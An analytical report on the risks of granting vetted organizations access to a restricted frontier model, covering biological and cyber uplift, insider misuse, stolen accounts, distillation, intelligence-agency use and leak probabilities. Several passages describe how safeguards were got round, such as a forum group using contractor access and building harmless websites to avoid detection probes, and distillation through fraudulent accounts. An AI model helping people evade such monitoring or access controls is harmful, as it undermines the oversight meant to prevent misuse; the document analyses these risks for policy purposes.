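The capability that Mythos adds should be measured against public models, not just the internet, because a hostile biologist could use both. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, human experts averaged 22 percent. The public model Opus 5 scored 55 percent, Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent and Mythos 5 scored 59 percent. Almost all of Mythos's advantage over human experts on this test was therefore already available in a public model.

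Opus 5's filters against weapons work are narrower than Fable's, and it answers the virology and toxicology questions that Fable passes to it. For much of this research, vetted users would therefore get answers from Mythos instead of Opus 5, which is a small improvement judging by the test scores.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, justifying the filters by saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The test scores and this claim could both be right, since a model might be only slightly better at answering questions but considerably better at a research project that lasts for weeks. The tests may also have limited Mythos's performance. The outside review estimated that human participants in one biological design test had two to ten times the model's resources. A trial comparing biologists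 using Mythos with biologists using Opus 5 on the same long project would be more informative than either the scores or the claim.

Any weakness in Fable's safeguards also narrows the gap. In long test conversations about biological weapons, Fable 5.1 responded safely 73 percent of the time through the API, down from 94 percent for Fable 5. An unsafe response isn't necessarily useful, though.

Any added risk from restricted models has to be measured against what open-weight models already provide. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's best closed model on hands-on biology knowledge in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI still concluded that releasing gpt-oss could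 add new biological capabilities. Anyone with suitable hardware has therefore had access to near-expert troubleshooting advice for more than a year, with no filter or monitoring, and newer open models are presumably better.

### Vetted researchers and the public

A member of the public who wanted to make a biological weapon would usually lack the training, laboratory and materials. A vetted biologist may have all three. The biologist would probably gain less than a member of the public from basic help and more from expert help, and could probably already do harm without AI.

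The claim about basic help is partly right. The clearest benefit in the laboratory trial was in growing cells, which many trained biologists already know how to do. But experts averaged only 22 percent on the virology test, so they also have a lot to gain from ordinary troubleshooting advice. Zhang and colleagues did not include a group of experts using models, so their trial cannot be used to estimate that gain.

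There is better evidence that expertise helps people get more out of a model. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it performed at the level of the user's own expertise. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found guessed figures and scaling errors in its work. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, while others built on them. In a real project, such a mistake could set a novice back by months. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much a model helped, but everyone in it was a novice, so it could hardly have detected such an effect.

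In the crop exercises, however, specialists gained less than generalists, or at least the model removed most of the specialists' advantage. But the generalists also had doctorates in biology. The person who gains most may therefore be a trained biologist working outside their specialty, who knows enough to notice a bad answer but not enough to do the work alone. So a developer reviewing an application from a cancer laboratory can't assume that its staff would be dangerous only in ways related to cancer.

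The best evidence on other means of causing harm comes from the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory had sent them. A model adds little to harm that someone can already do. It adds more if it lets them attempt something that was previously beyond them, much as the skilled criminals in the earlier calculation went after a bigger target. For now, Mythos's lack of new ideas limits that danger.

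State weapons programs are the extreme case of a user with expertise and equipment. They would probably gain more from a vetted organization's account than any amateur would, but they also have better alternatives. In February 2026, Anthropic could not rule out that the public model Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs. It also thinks a determined effort by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

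### How biology differs from cybersecurity

Far fewer people need help with dangerous pathogens than with exploits, so Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and still have a useful product. In August it rewrote the filter, which cut biology requests sent to another model by about 85 percent. Most of the people who benefited wanted help with things like lab results, symptoms or coursework.

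The professionals are harder to serve because a weapons program could describe its work in much the same terms as theirs. Scientists who make live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A fairly small vetted group could cover most of the legitimate need, but the developer would have to judge each applicant's purpose as well as their requests.

Few people seem to want a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers notable misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of its biological cases, WDBO reported, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos.

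An accident at Anthropic also provided a limited test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 contractors used the company's models for eleven months without the biology filters. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull. That is reassuring about ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about the very rare person who would try to build a biological weapon. If one person in a million would try, a random group of 50,000 would include no such person about 95 percent of the time.

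Defenses also take longer to develop in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization. Biologists could use early access to work on vaccines, treatments and detection, but they could not expect to protect a population before a rival released a similar model.

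An exploit can be dangerous as soon as the model has written it, whereas a biological plan still requires materials and perhaps months of laboratory work. If the developer closes the account during that time, the attacker can no longer use the model to solve problems that come up. But the crop teams finished their plans in 16 hours, so an attacker might already have the most valuable part of the model's help before anyone reviewed the conversations.

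The largest difference is how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose the chance of a leak to someone who wants to cause a pandemic is 0.01 percent, the model raises their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and the pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The leak is 50 times less likely than in the earlier cyber example and the uplift is 60 times smaller, but the added expected harm is $1 million instead of $150,000.

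These numbers are invented, and better ones will be hard to get. Testers can check an exploit by running it, but Anthropic could not check before launch whether the biological designs from Mythos 5 would have worked. If the true uplift in the example were 1 point instead of 0.1, the added harm would be $10 million. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues', with 153 people and eight weeks of laboratory work, could not distinguish an uplift of 0.1 points from an uplift of 1 point.

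## How could access given to a vetted organization end in misuse?

Someone who works for the vetted organization might misuse the restricted model, or an outsider might get in by stealing an employee's login or going through a supplier. A rival developer might copy the model by training its own model on the restricted model's answers. The organization itself might also use the model in a way that others would consider misuse.

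Some of these events could happen without any partner program. A leak from a developer's contractor belongs in the baseline if the contractor could use the model before the first partner joined, whereas a leak from a partner is a risk added by admitting that partner.

### A dishonest employee

An employee of a vetted organization has a valid login and a good excuse for asking dangerous-looking questions. They could use the model to attack someone, either for their own profit or for a criminal group that pays them. The group would get only as much work as one person can do without colleagues noticing, and would lose its access when the employee leaves.

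Background checks, which Anthropic requires for its Red Team tier, should keep out people with a known record, but they can't identify someone who develops a grudge or a gambling debt a year after joining. The developer relies on monitoring to catch that person, and monitoring works better for some jobs than others. A bank programmer's request for a computer worm stands out, but a penetration tester's request for an attack on a mail server looks routine even if the server's owner never hired the firm.

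The firm has a list of its clients, which the developer usually lacks. This is a good argument for letting an organization review its own staff, as Anthropic plans to under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, nobody at Anthropic will read the system's alerts.

A reviewer at the vetted organization who can look up its client list will catch things that Anthropic's staff would miss. But this only helps if someone reads the alerts, and security teams tend to have more than they can read. At a small firm, the reviewer may also be the person under suspicion or a friend of theirs.

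Monitoring doesn't help if an employee steals results instead of misusing the model. Suppose a partner assigns an engineer to look for flaws in a popular file-transfer program. The engineer asks the model only legitimate questions, reports what it finds, and sells a copy of the report before the vendor issues a patch. Dishonest security staff could do this long before AI, but Glasswing's thousands of findings give them far more to steal. Quick patching and limits on who sees the findings probably reduce this risk more than any control on the model.

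### A stolen or shared account

Someone who steals a login can do whatever the account allows, and the thief could be a state or a criminal group that would never have passed the vetting.

Most of Anthropic's security requirements address credential theft. A phishing-resistant login method makes a stolen password much less useful, and replacing API keys every seven days limits how long a stolen key works. A key stolen at a random moment still works for three and a half days on average, which is a fairly loose limit for an automated attacker. The ExploitGym benchmark gave Mythos Preview two hours per flaw, so a thief could make about 40 attempts in that time, one after another, or many more in parallel.

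Login rules also depend on the real user wanting to keep other people out. An employee who lends an account to a friend, or rents it to a criminal, can pass the login check on the approved device and then let the other person write the requests. The developer might notice a sudden change of subject or activity at strange hours, though automated scans run at strange hours too.

Resellers already sell shared access to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how they run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that the company bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Resellers are unlikely to get that many fake security firms through a vetting program, so banning a vetted account should have a more lasting effect. But a reseller needs only one vetted account, and could charge far more for access to it.

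Resellers could also apply for an account under false pretenses. Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through security research programs, educational accounts and startup accounts. It has since strengthened the checks on all three. Unlike a stolen account, an account obtained this way has no honest user who might notice the intruder.

### A weakly secured supplier

The best-documented case of outsiders using Mythos Preview without permission involved a supplier. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access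 to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, so there is little doubt that the group had access.

The forum is a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One member had permission to use some of Anthropic's models through contract work for a company that evaluates them. The group combined this permission with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training company that works with several leading developers. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg at length, the group could reportedly also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

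The access lasted at least two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still described it as continuing two days after Bloomberg's report. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center, reported that Anthropic had revoked the access by April 28 and that three people were involved. That count may not be exact, because the bulletin gets the model's release date wrong by a week. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) compared the group's access with that of CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

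The group reportedly did nothing harmful with the model. Bloomberg's source said the group's members wanted to play with new models, used Mythos Preview for tasks like building simple websites, and sent it no requests related to cybersecurity. This account comes from the group's side, and people who admit to unauthorized access have reason to make it sound innocent. The source also said the group built the websites to keep Anthropic from noticing the unauthorized use.

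That seems to have worked. Anthropic's probes are meant to detect dangerous requests, and building a website doesn't involve any. Anthropic did not say in its published statements whether the probes covered the contractor's traffic. The monitoring may still have helped, because fear of detection apparently kept the group from using the model's most dangerous capabilities. A criminal group with a target in mind might have accepted the risk of detection, used the model heavily for a few days, and left.

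Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' environments. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the company had no sign of activity beyond that vendor or effects on its own systems. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the access from journalists, though it didn't say so. After revoking the access, it reported no other concerns about access control.

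Several security specialists saw the episode as a failure of restricted release. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link". David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

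Lindner may well be right about partners, but the leak, as reported, is not an example of a partner leaking. The forum member had permission through work evaluating Anthropic's models, and none of these reports traces the access to a Glasswing partner. The group also had access to other unreleased models, which suggests a source other than Glasswing, because Glasswing was offering only Mythos Preview. Since a developer needs evaluators whether or not it has partners, the leak seems to belong in the baseline, and it would be a mistake to use it to estimate how often partners leak.

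This is not certain, for two reasons. Bloomberg did not name the contractor, so outsiders cannot check whether the same company was also one of Glasswing's unnamed members. Publicity about the program may also have made the model a more attractive target. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software, another security company, said that Anthropic's marketing had effectively set a challenge. But Fortune had revealed the model before the announcement, after a security lapse exposed details in a public database, so members of a forum devoted to unreleased models would probably have looked for it anyway.

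The natural remedy is to give each contractor access only to the models it is testing, and only during the test. This would probably have kept the group away from some of the other models, but not from Mythos Preview if the contractor's job was to test it.

A leak through a partner's supplier would also count as a harm from the program. A bank that truthfully attests to its own security may know little about the security of the outside firm that maintains its laptops.

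Refusing partners would not rid the developer of supplier risk. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, described how AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in October. The agents belonged to outside researchers at a group called Cathedral, and the partner program played no part in the breach. They got some sales, personnel and IT data, including pay details and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said it had noticed part of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had closed the access the same day. It also said nobody had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

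### The report of access by a China-linked group

A more serious allegation, with much thinner evidence, appeared in June, just after the White House ordered Anthropic to restrict who could use Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the Semafor news article *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti cited one unnamed source for this claim and wrote that it was unclear which organization had used the model, how it had gained access, and how the White House had found out.

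Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the restrictions, which is narrower than denying that the access occurred. Officials might have had a sound suspicion and not shared it, or their suspicion might have been mistaken. The White House did not immediately respond to Semafor.

Lindner had said in April that if a random Discord group could get the model, China had already done so. He was guessing from general experience, so his remark does not corroborate the Semafor report. The guess is reasonable, because a state intelligence service has far more skill and patience than a few hobbyists. But the same reasoning applies to almost any valuable secret held by a private company, so it doesn't show whether this one got out.

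Not knowing how the group would have gained access matters as much as the missing evidence. If the group stole a partner's account, the access would be a downside of Glasswing. If it broke into Anthropic, or used the same contractor as the Discord group, the access would have been possible without Glasswing. Until somebody establishes which happened, an analyst can't sensibly attribute the access to Glasswing or rule that out.

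### Copying the model through its answers

Albergotti also raised the possibility that China could copy Mythos by distillation. A distilled copy is normally less capable than the original, but the copier has its weights, so Anthropic can't withdraw it by closing an account. If the copier publishes the weights, everyone gains the copy's capabilities, which permanently raises the public baseline.

Most of the public evidence about this comes from Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

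In June, Anthropic made a bigger accusation, telling US senators in a letter that Alibaba's Qwen lab was behind about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) carries the Reuters account of the letter.

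Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the letter for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when they wrote. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate, but objects to competitors using it on Claude through fake accounts. Its evidence for the February campaigns includes network addresses and data attached to the requests, which outsiders can't examine. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in the matter.

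If the accusations are right, copiers used fake accounts to carry out tens of millions of exchanges with public models, so a copier doesn't need a vetted account. In their letter to the senators, Anthropic's executives linked distillation to China's efforts to reach Mythos Preview's capabilities. But Fable limits what a copier can extract, because it diverts requests for exploits and suspected distillation to a weaker model.

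If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, and K3 writes exploits poorly for that reason, a few months of Mythos's answers to a vetted penetration testing firm could supply the missing training data and be very valuable to the next developer that trains a model this way. Anthropic lifts only some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 for vetted users, so the filter against distillation may still apply to them.

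The filter would be less likely to catch distillation by a vetted partner. Anthropic recognizes distillation mostly by a huge number of similar requests about one narrow skill, and honest security work can produce the same pattern. A partner that checks the FreeBSD kernel file by file would send about 35,000 nearly identical requests, all about finding flaws. A dishonest employee there could save the answers and pass them to another developer without sending any unusual requests.

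Even a deliberate campaign might not stand out. DeepSeek's share of the February total was just over 150,000 exchanges. Spread across the 75 users of a Red Team account over six months, that is about 16 per user per working day. A campaign the size of MiniMax's would require nearly 1,400 per user per day, which a developer ought to notice. It's unclear how many exchanges it would take to copy Mythos's skill at writing exploits, so it's hard to say which comparison is more relevant.

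Usage limits help, as does Anthropic's refusal to approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model. Contracts may deter large partners such as Google, which builds competing models but has much more to lose from a lawsuit than the owner of a fake account does. Contracts would do little to deter a front company.

### Misuse by the organization itself

Login rules, background checks and internal reviews work only if the organization wants to prevent misuse, so they are of no use if its managers order it. For instance, a security firm might break into the systems of a client's competitor, or a company might spy on journalists who write about it.

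Reviews by the customer are the clearest example, because the alert would go to the organization that was misusing the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its enterprise system protects privacy and still lets malicious use be policed. It is hard to see how the system could police misuse by the customer itself, unless some exception lets Anthropic read the alerts. Having Anthropic keep the conversations is a better control, because it can then look for patterns without asking the customer. This control fails if the organization has a retention exemption or describes an illegal target as a client.

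Private organizations are at least subject to ordinary law. A company that hacks a competitor commits a crime in most countries, and its employees can report it. But misuse by a government agency may be legal under its own country's law.

### Intelligence and military use

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, according to two sources. One of them said the NSA was among the organizations to which Anthropic had given access without announcing it. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was then calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and trying to stop its vendors from using the company. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model. Britain's equivalent agencies said they had access through the AI Security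 Institute.

Some of the use was defensive. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) quoted an unnamed official who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly secure government systems through Glasswing. It identified some vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner went further at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. The official cautioned that a flaw found within hours can't necessarily be exploited that quickly.

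The evidence of offensive use is weaker. In June the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the arrangement, reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt it. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarized the report and noted that the engineers' part in live operations was unclear. The likely targets included networks in China and Iran. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary for a military readership, treated the use of Mythos in offensive missions as unconfirmed. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and has probably tried the model for that purpose, but none of these sources gives an example.

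In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the NSA could no longer use the newer model. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by late August the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models. By then the agency also had a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models. Under the president's order, that testing can begin up to a month before public release, so an agency may get an unreleased model as a tester even if the developer refuses to admit it as a partner. If the testing terms don't forbid operational use, the refusal would prevent less misuse than it appears to.

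### Why vetting for trustworthiness is not enough

Vetting can establish that an agency is what it claims to be, protects its systems and obeys the law. People who agree on all of that could still disagree about whether the agency should have the model.

Whether a use counts as misuse can depend on whose laws apply. Using an AI model to break into an Iranian ministry's network may be legal for the NSA and is surely a crime in Iran. Many Americans who approve of it would object if China's intelligence service used a similar model against the US Treasury. A developer may have good reasons to help its own government and refuse others, but checking how reliable each agency is won't reveal them.

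The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about whether a developer can prohibit lawful uses of its model. During negotiations over a $200 million contract in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two sides could disagree about this without either suspecting the other of planning anything illegal. Some defense officials argued that a supplier with such conditions might not be available when the military needed it.

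The democratic case for the Pentagon's position is that voters can replace a government but have no say in who runs an AI company. But a law can permit more than legislators intended once technology changes. They may have tolerated the collection of millions of messages because no agency had enough analysts to read them, and an agency could legally use a model to read them all.

Giving an agency Mythos rather than Fable, the public version, probably adds little risk of this kind of surveillance. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity and biology, among other things, but not the sorting of intercepted messages, so it should be about as good as Mythos at that task. Anthropic's usage rules are the main obstacle, and an agency that obtained an exception to them could do the work with either model. Access to Mythos matters more for offensive hacking, though even there a state with skilled hackers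 would gain mostly speed and volume.

A developer can write limits into its contract with an intelligence agency and withdraw access if the agency breaks them, but it first has to find out about the breach. The agency would be reluctant to let the company's reviewers read its requests. The developer's own engineers working inside the agency might know more, although secrecy laws could prevent them from telling their employer. The developer would also have to be willing to withdraw access. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for insisting on its terms, and a developer that cut off an agency in the middle of an operation could face a harsher response.

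An agency's aims can also change after the developer has vetted it. A new government may appoint different leaders or get the law amended, and the agency would still have its account.

Finally, criminals can obtain hacking tools that an agency developed lawfully. If an agency finds a flaw in widely used software and keeps it secret for its own operations instead of reporting it to the vendor, everyone who uses the software remains exposed. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. About a month later, attackers whom the US government identified as North Korean used one of them in the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many organizations had not installed it. Mythos could help an agency build a much larger collection of such tools, and Anthropic could not recall them if someone stole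 them.

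## When does admitting another organization raise or lower the total risk?

Every organization a developer admits brings its own employees, logins and suppliers, and therefore its own chance of a leak. In late April 2026, about a week after the first reports of unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to expand Project Glasswing from about 50 organizations to about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which drew on reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, officials objected because they feared that wider access would lead to misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own use of the model.

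The second reason is limited computing power, which isn't a form of misuse but can still affect the total risk. If computing power is scarce, a new member's scans displace someone else's, so the new member adds less protection than it seems to. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that AI adviser David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson disagreed, saying that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). One of the government users was the NSA, which may have been using the model partly to attack foreign networks, so slower service for the government would not necessarily have hurt defenders.

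The White House did not issue an order. The newsletter essay *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026) argues that no law gave the White House the power to stop Anthropic from serving other American companies. But Anthropic was in court with the government over the Pentagon's supply chain label and had good reason to avoid a second dispute.

About five weeks later, on June 2, Anthropic announced that it was admitting roughly 150 organizations, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks but did not say whether the two objections had been resolved. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications providers. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected "hundreds of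 thousands" of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

### The chance of at least one leak

In the invented example from earlier, each organization's access had a 0.5 percent chance of reaching a criminal group over six months. If leaks are independent, the chance that none of n organizations leaks is 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 22 percent for 50 organizations, 45 percent for 120 and 63 percent for 200.

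On these numbers, the White House's worry was reasonable, because the plan it opposed would have doubled the chance of a leak. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions that every organization is equally likely to leak and that each leak has its own cause. The table shows the result if half of each organization's risk comes from a cause they all share, or if every organization after the first 50 is twice as likely to leak.

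| Organizations | Independent leaks | Half the risk from a shared cause | Later entrants twice as likely to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 12% | 22% |
| 120 | 45% | 26% | 61% |
| 200 | 63% | 40% | 83% |

A shared cause could be a login service that every member uses. In the extreme case, a break-in at that service is the only way accounts can leak, and the chance of a leak stays at 0.5 percent whether the program has 50 members or 200. But with 200 members, the break-in would expose all 200 accounts at once, so the expected number of leaked accounts is still one.

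How much a criminal group gains from stealing extra accounts depends on what it wants. A second account adds little if the group wants to use the model against one target, but if it wants the members' lists of unpatched flaws, it gains from every account.

The one well-documented leak, through a contractor's access, apparently had a cause that didn't depend on the number of partners.

Later entrants could well be less secure. The first partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which have large security teams. New members must meet Anthropic's security requirements, but Anthropic (2026) has also described the defenders of critical infrastructure as severely short of resources. A water company may therefore need the model more than Microsoft does and be worse at protecting its account. But a water company with five users has fewer people to trick or bribe than a technology company with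 thousands. The limits of 25 and 75 users in Anthropic's current program probably reduce this risk as much as the quality of a member's security department does.

The calculation changes again if one leak gives everyone the capability. This could happen if a thief copied the model through its answers and published the copy. The first leak would then do nearly all the damage. The first organization in the program adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of that leak, the 51st adds 0.39, and the 201st adds only 0.18, because by then somebody else has probably leaked already. In the earlier example, a leak did $30 million of expected damage, so one organization on its own added $150,000. If only the first leak counts, the 201st adds about $55,000. (A published copy would do far more than $30 million of damage, but the 201st organization would still add only 37 percent as much as the first.)

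Late entrants appear to add little risk only because earlier ones have already made a leak likely, which is a bad reason to treat them as low-risk. Small increases can also add up, so a developer would do better to set a limit for the whole program than to judge each applicant separately. Improving existing members' security can also reduce the total risk more than turning new ones away. With 200 members, halving each member's chance of a leak lowers the chance of any leak from 63 percent to 39 percent, while cutting the program to 120 members lowers it only to 45 percent.

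None of this works for hundreds of thousands of users. If 100,000 organizations each have the same 0.5 percent chance of a leak, the expected number of leaks is 500. To keep the chance of any leak at 22 percent, each organization's chance would have to be about one in 400,000, and no vetting process could establish that. At that scale, a developer has to assume that some criminals have access and rely on whatever blocking remains in the version that most members receive. This is a good argument for tiers like Anthropic's, where the largest group of users has the most safeguards.

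### What the partners found and fixed

The main benefit to weigh against these leaks is that partners find flaws in their own and other people's software. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic said that most partners had found hundreds each, and that several had reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

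The later totals are much larger. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 from April to October by scanning open-source software itself. So far, over 33,000 of all these flaws carry a severity rating of high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey that covered only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to respond.

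Outsiders can't tell how many of the partners' flaws have been fixed. A company that finds a flaw in its own product often fixes it quietly, and a flaw in a cloud service may never get a public record. Some indirect evidence suggests that companies are fixing many flaws. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organizations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

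The figures for open-source software are public and less encouraging. The table covers flaws of every severity. It combines Anthropic's May count of candidates and the May disclosure figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) with the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
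| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, reports only 217 fixes, including 15 added since early September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this figure with the larger one and found that both come from Anthropic. The smaller figure is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the larger includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of protection, because a released fix protects users whether or not the maintainer replied.

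Even with the larger number, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known fix. Some of those reports are probably wrong, because 3,225 of the 5,087 went to maintainers without an outside check. Some are also recent, and fixes take time. But the number of unpatched reports grew from about 1,500 in May to about 4,500 in November.

### Why fixing lags behind finding

A model can produce a plausible report of a flaw in minutes, but people have to do the slower work that follows. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the suspected flaws and judge how serious each one is. Someone also has to check whether a fix already exists and write a report that the maintainer can use. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94 percent of those reviewed, but Anthropic says it has not yet passed on many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

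The maintainer then has to design a patch that fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. In May, this took an average of two weeks for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own code can do this faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a public model less capable than Mythos Preview.

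Inaccurate reports make the queue longer. Cornelißen relays an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The curl project, where Mythos Preview had earlier found one minor flaw, later received a series of reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers rejected 19 of the 34 made public, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The 94 percent figure is compatible with curl's experience because the outside firms count a bug as valid even if the maintainer considers it unimportant or already knows about it. Such reports still take up maintainers' time.

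Anthropic's spending initially favored finding vulnerabilities over fixing them. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. The credits can also pay for writing patches, and many partners use the model for that, but the credits don't pay volunteers to check the patches.

### How a known flaw can be more dangerous than an unknown one

A flaw that nobody has noticed can't be used in an attack. Once a partner has found and described it, somebody could steal the description from the partner, Anthropic, a reviewing firm or the maintainer.

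A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was. In *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, Markovic (2026) calls patches roadmaps for attackers and reports that a growing share of fixes are incomplete.

Organizations are slow to install patches even when the danger is obvious. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 1,300 security leaders, 54 percent of whom said their organization knowingly leaves serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes. The figure was 66 percent among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. The survey's sponsor, Chainguard, sells software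 components meant to solve this problem, but respondents had little reason to invent this answer.

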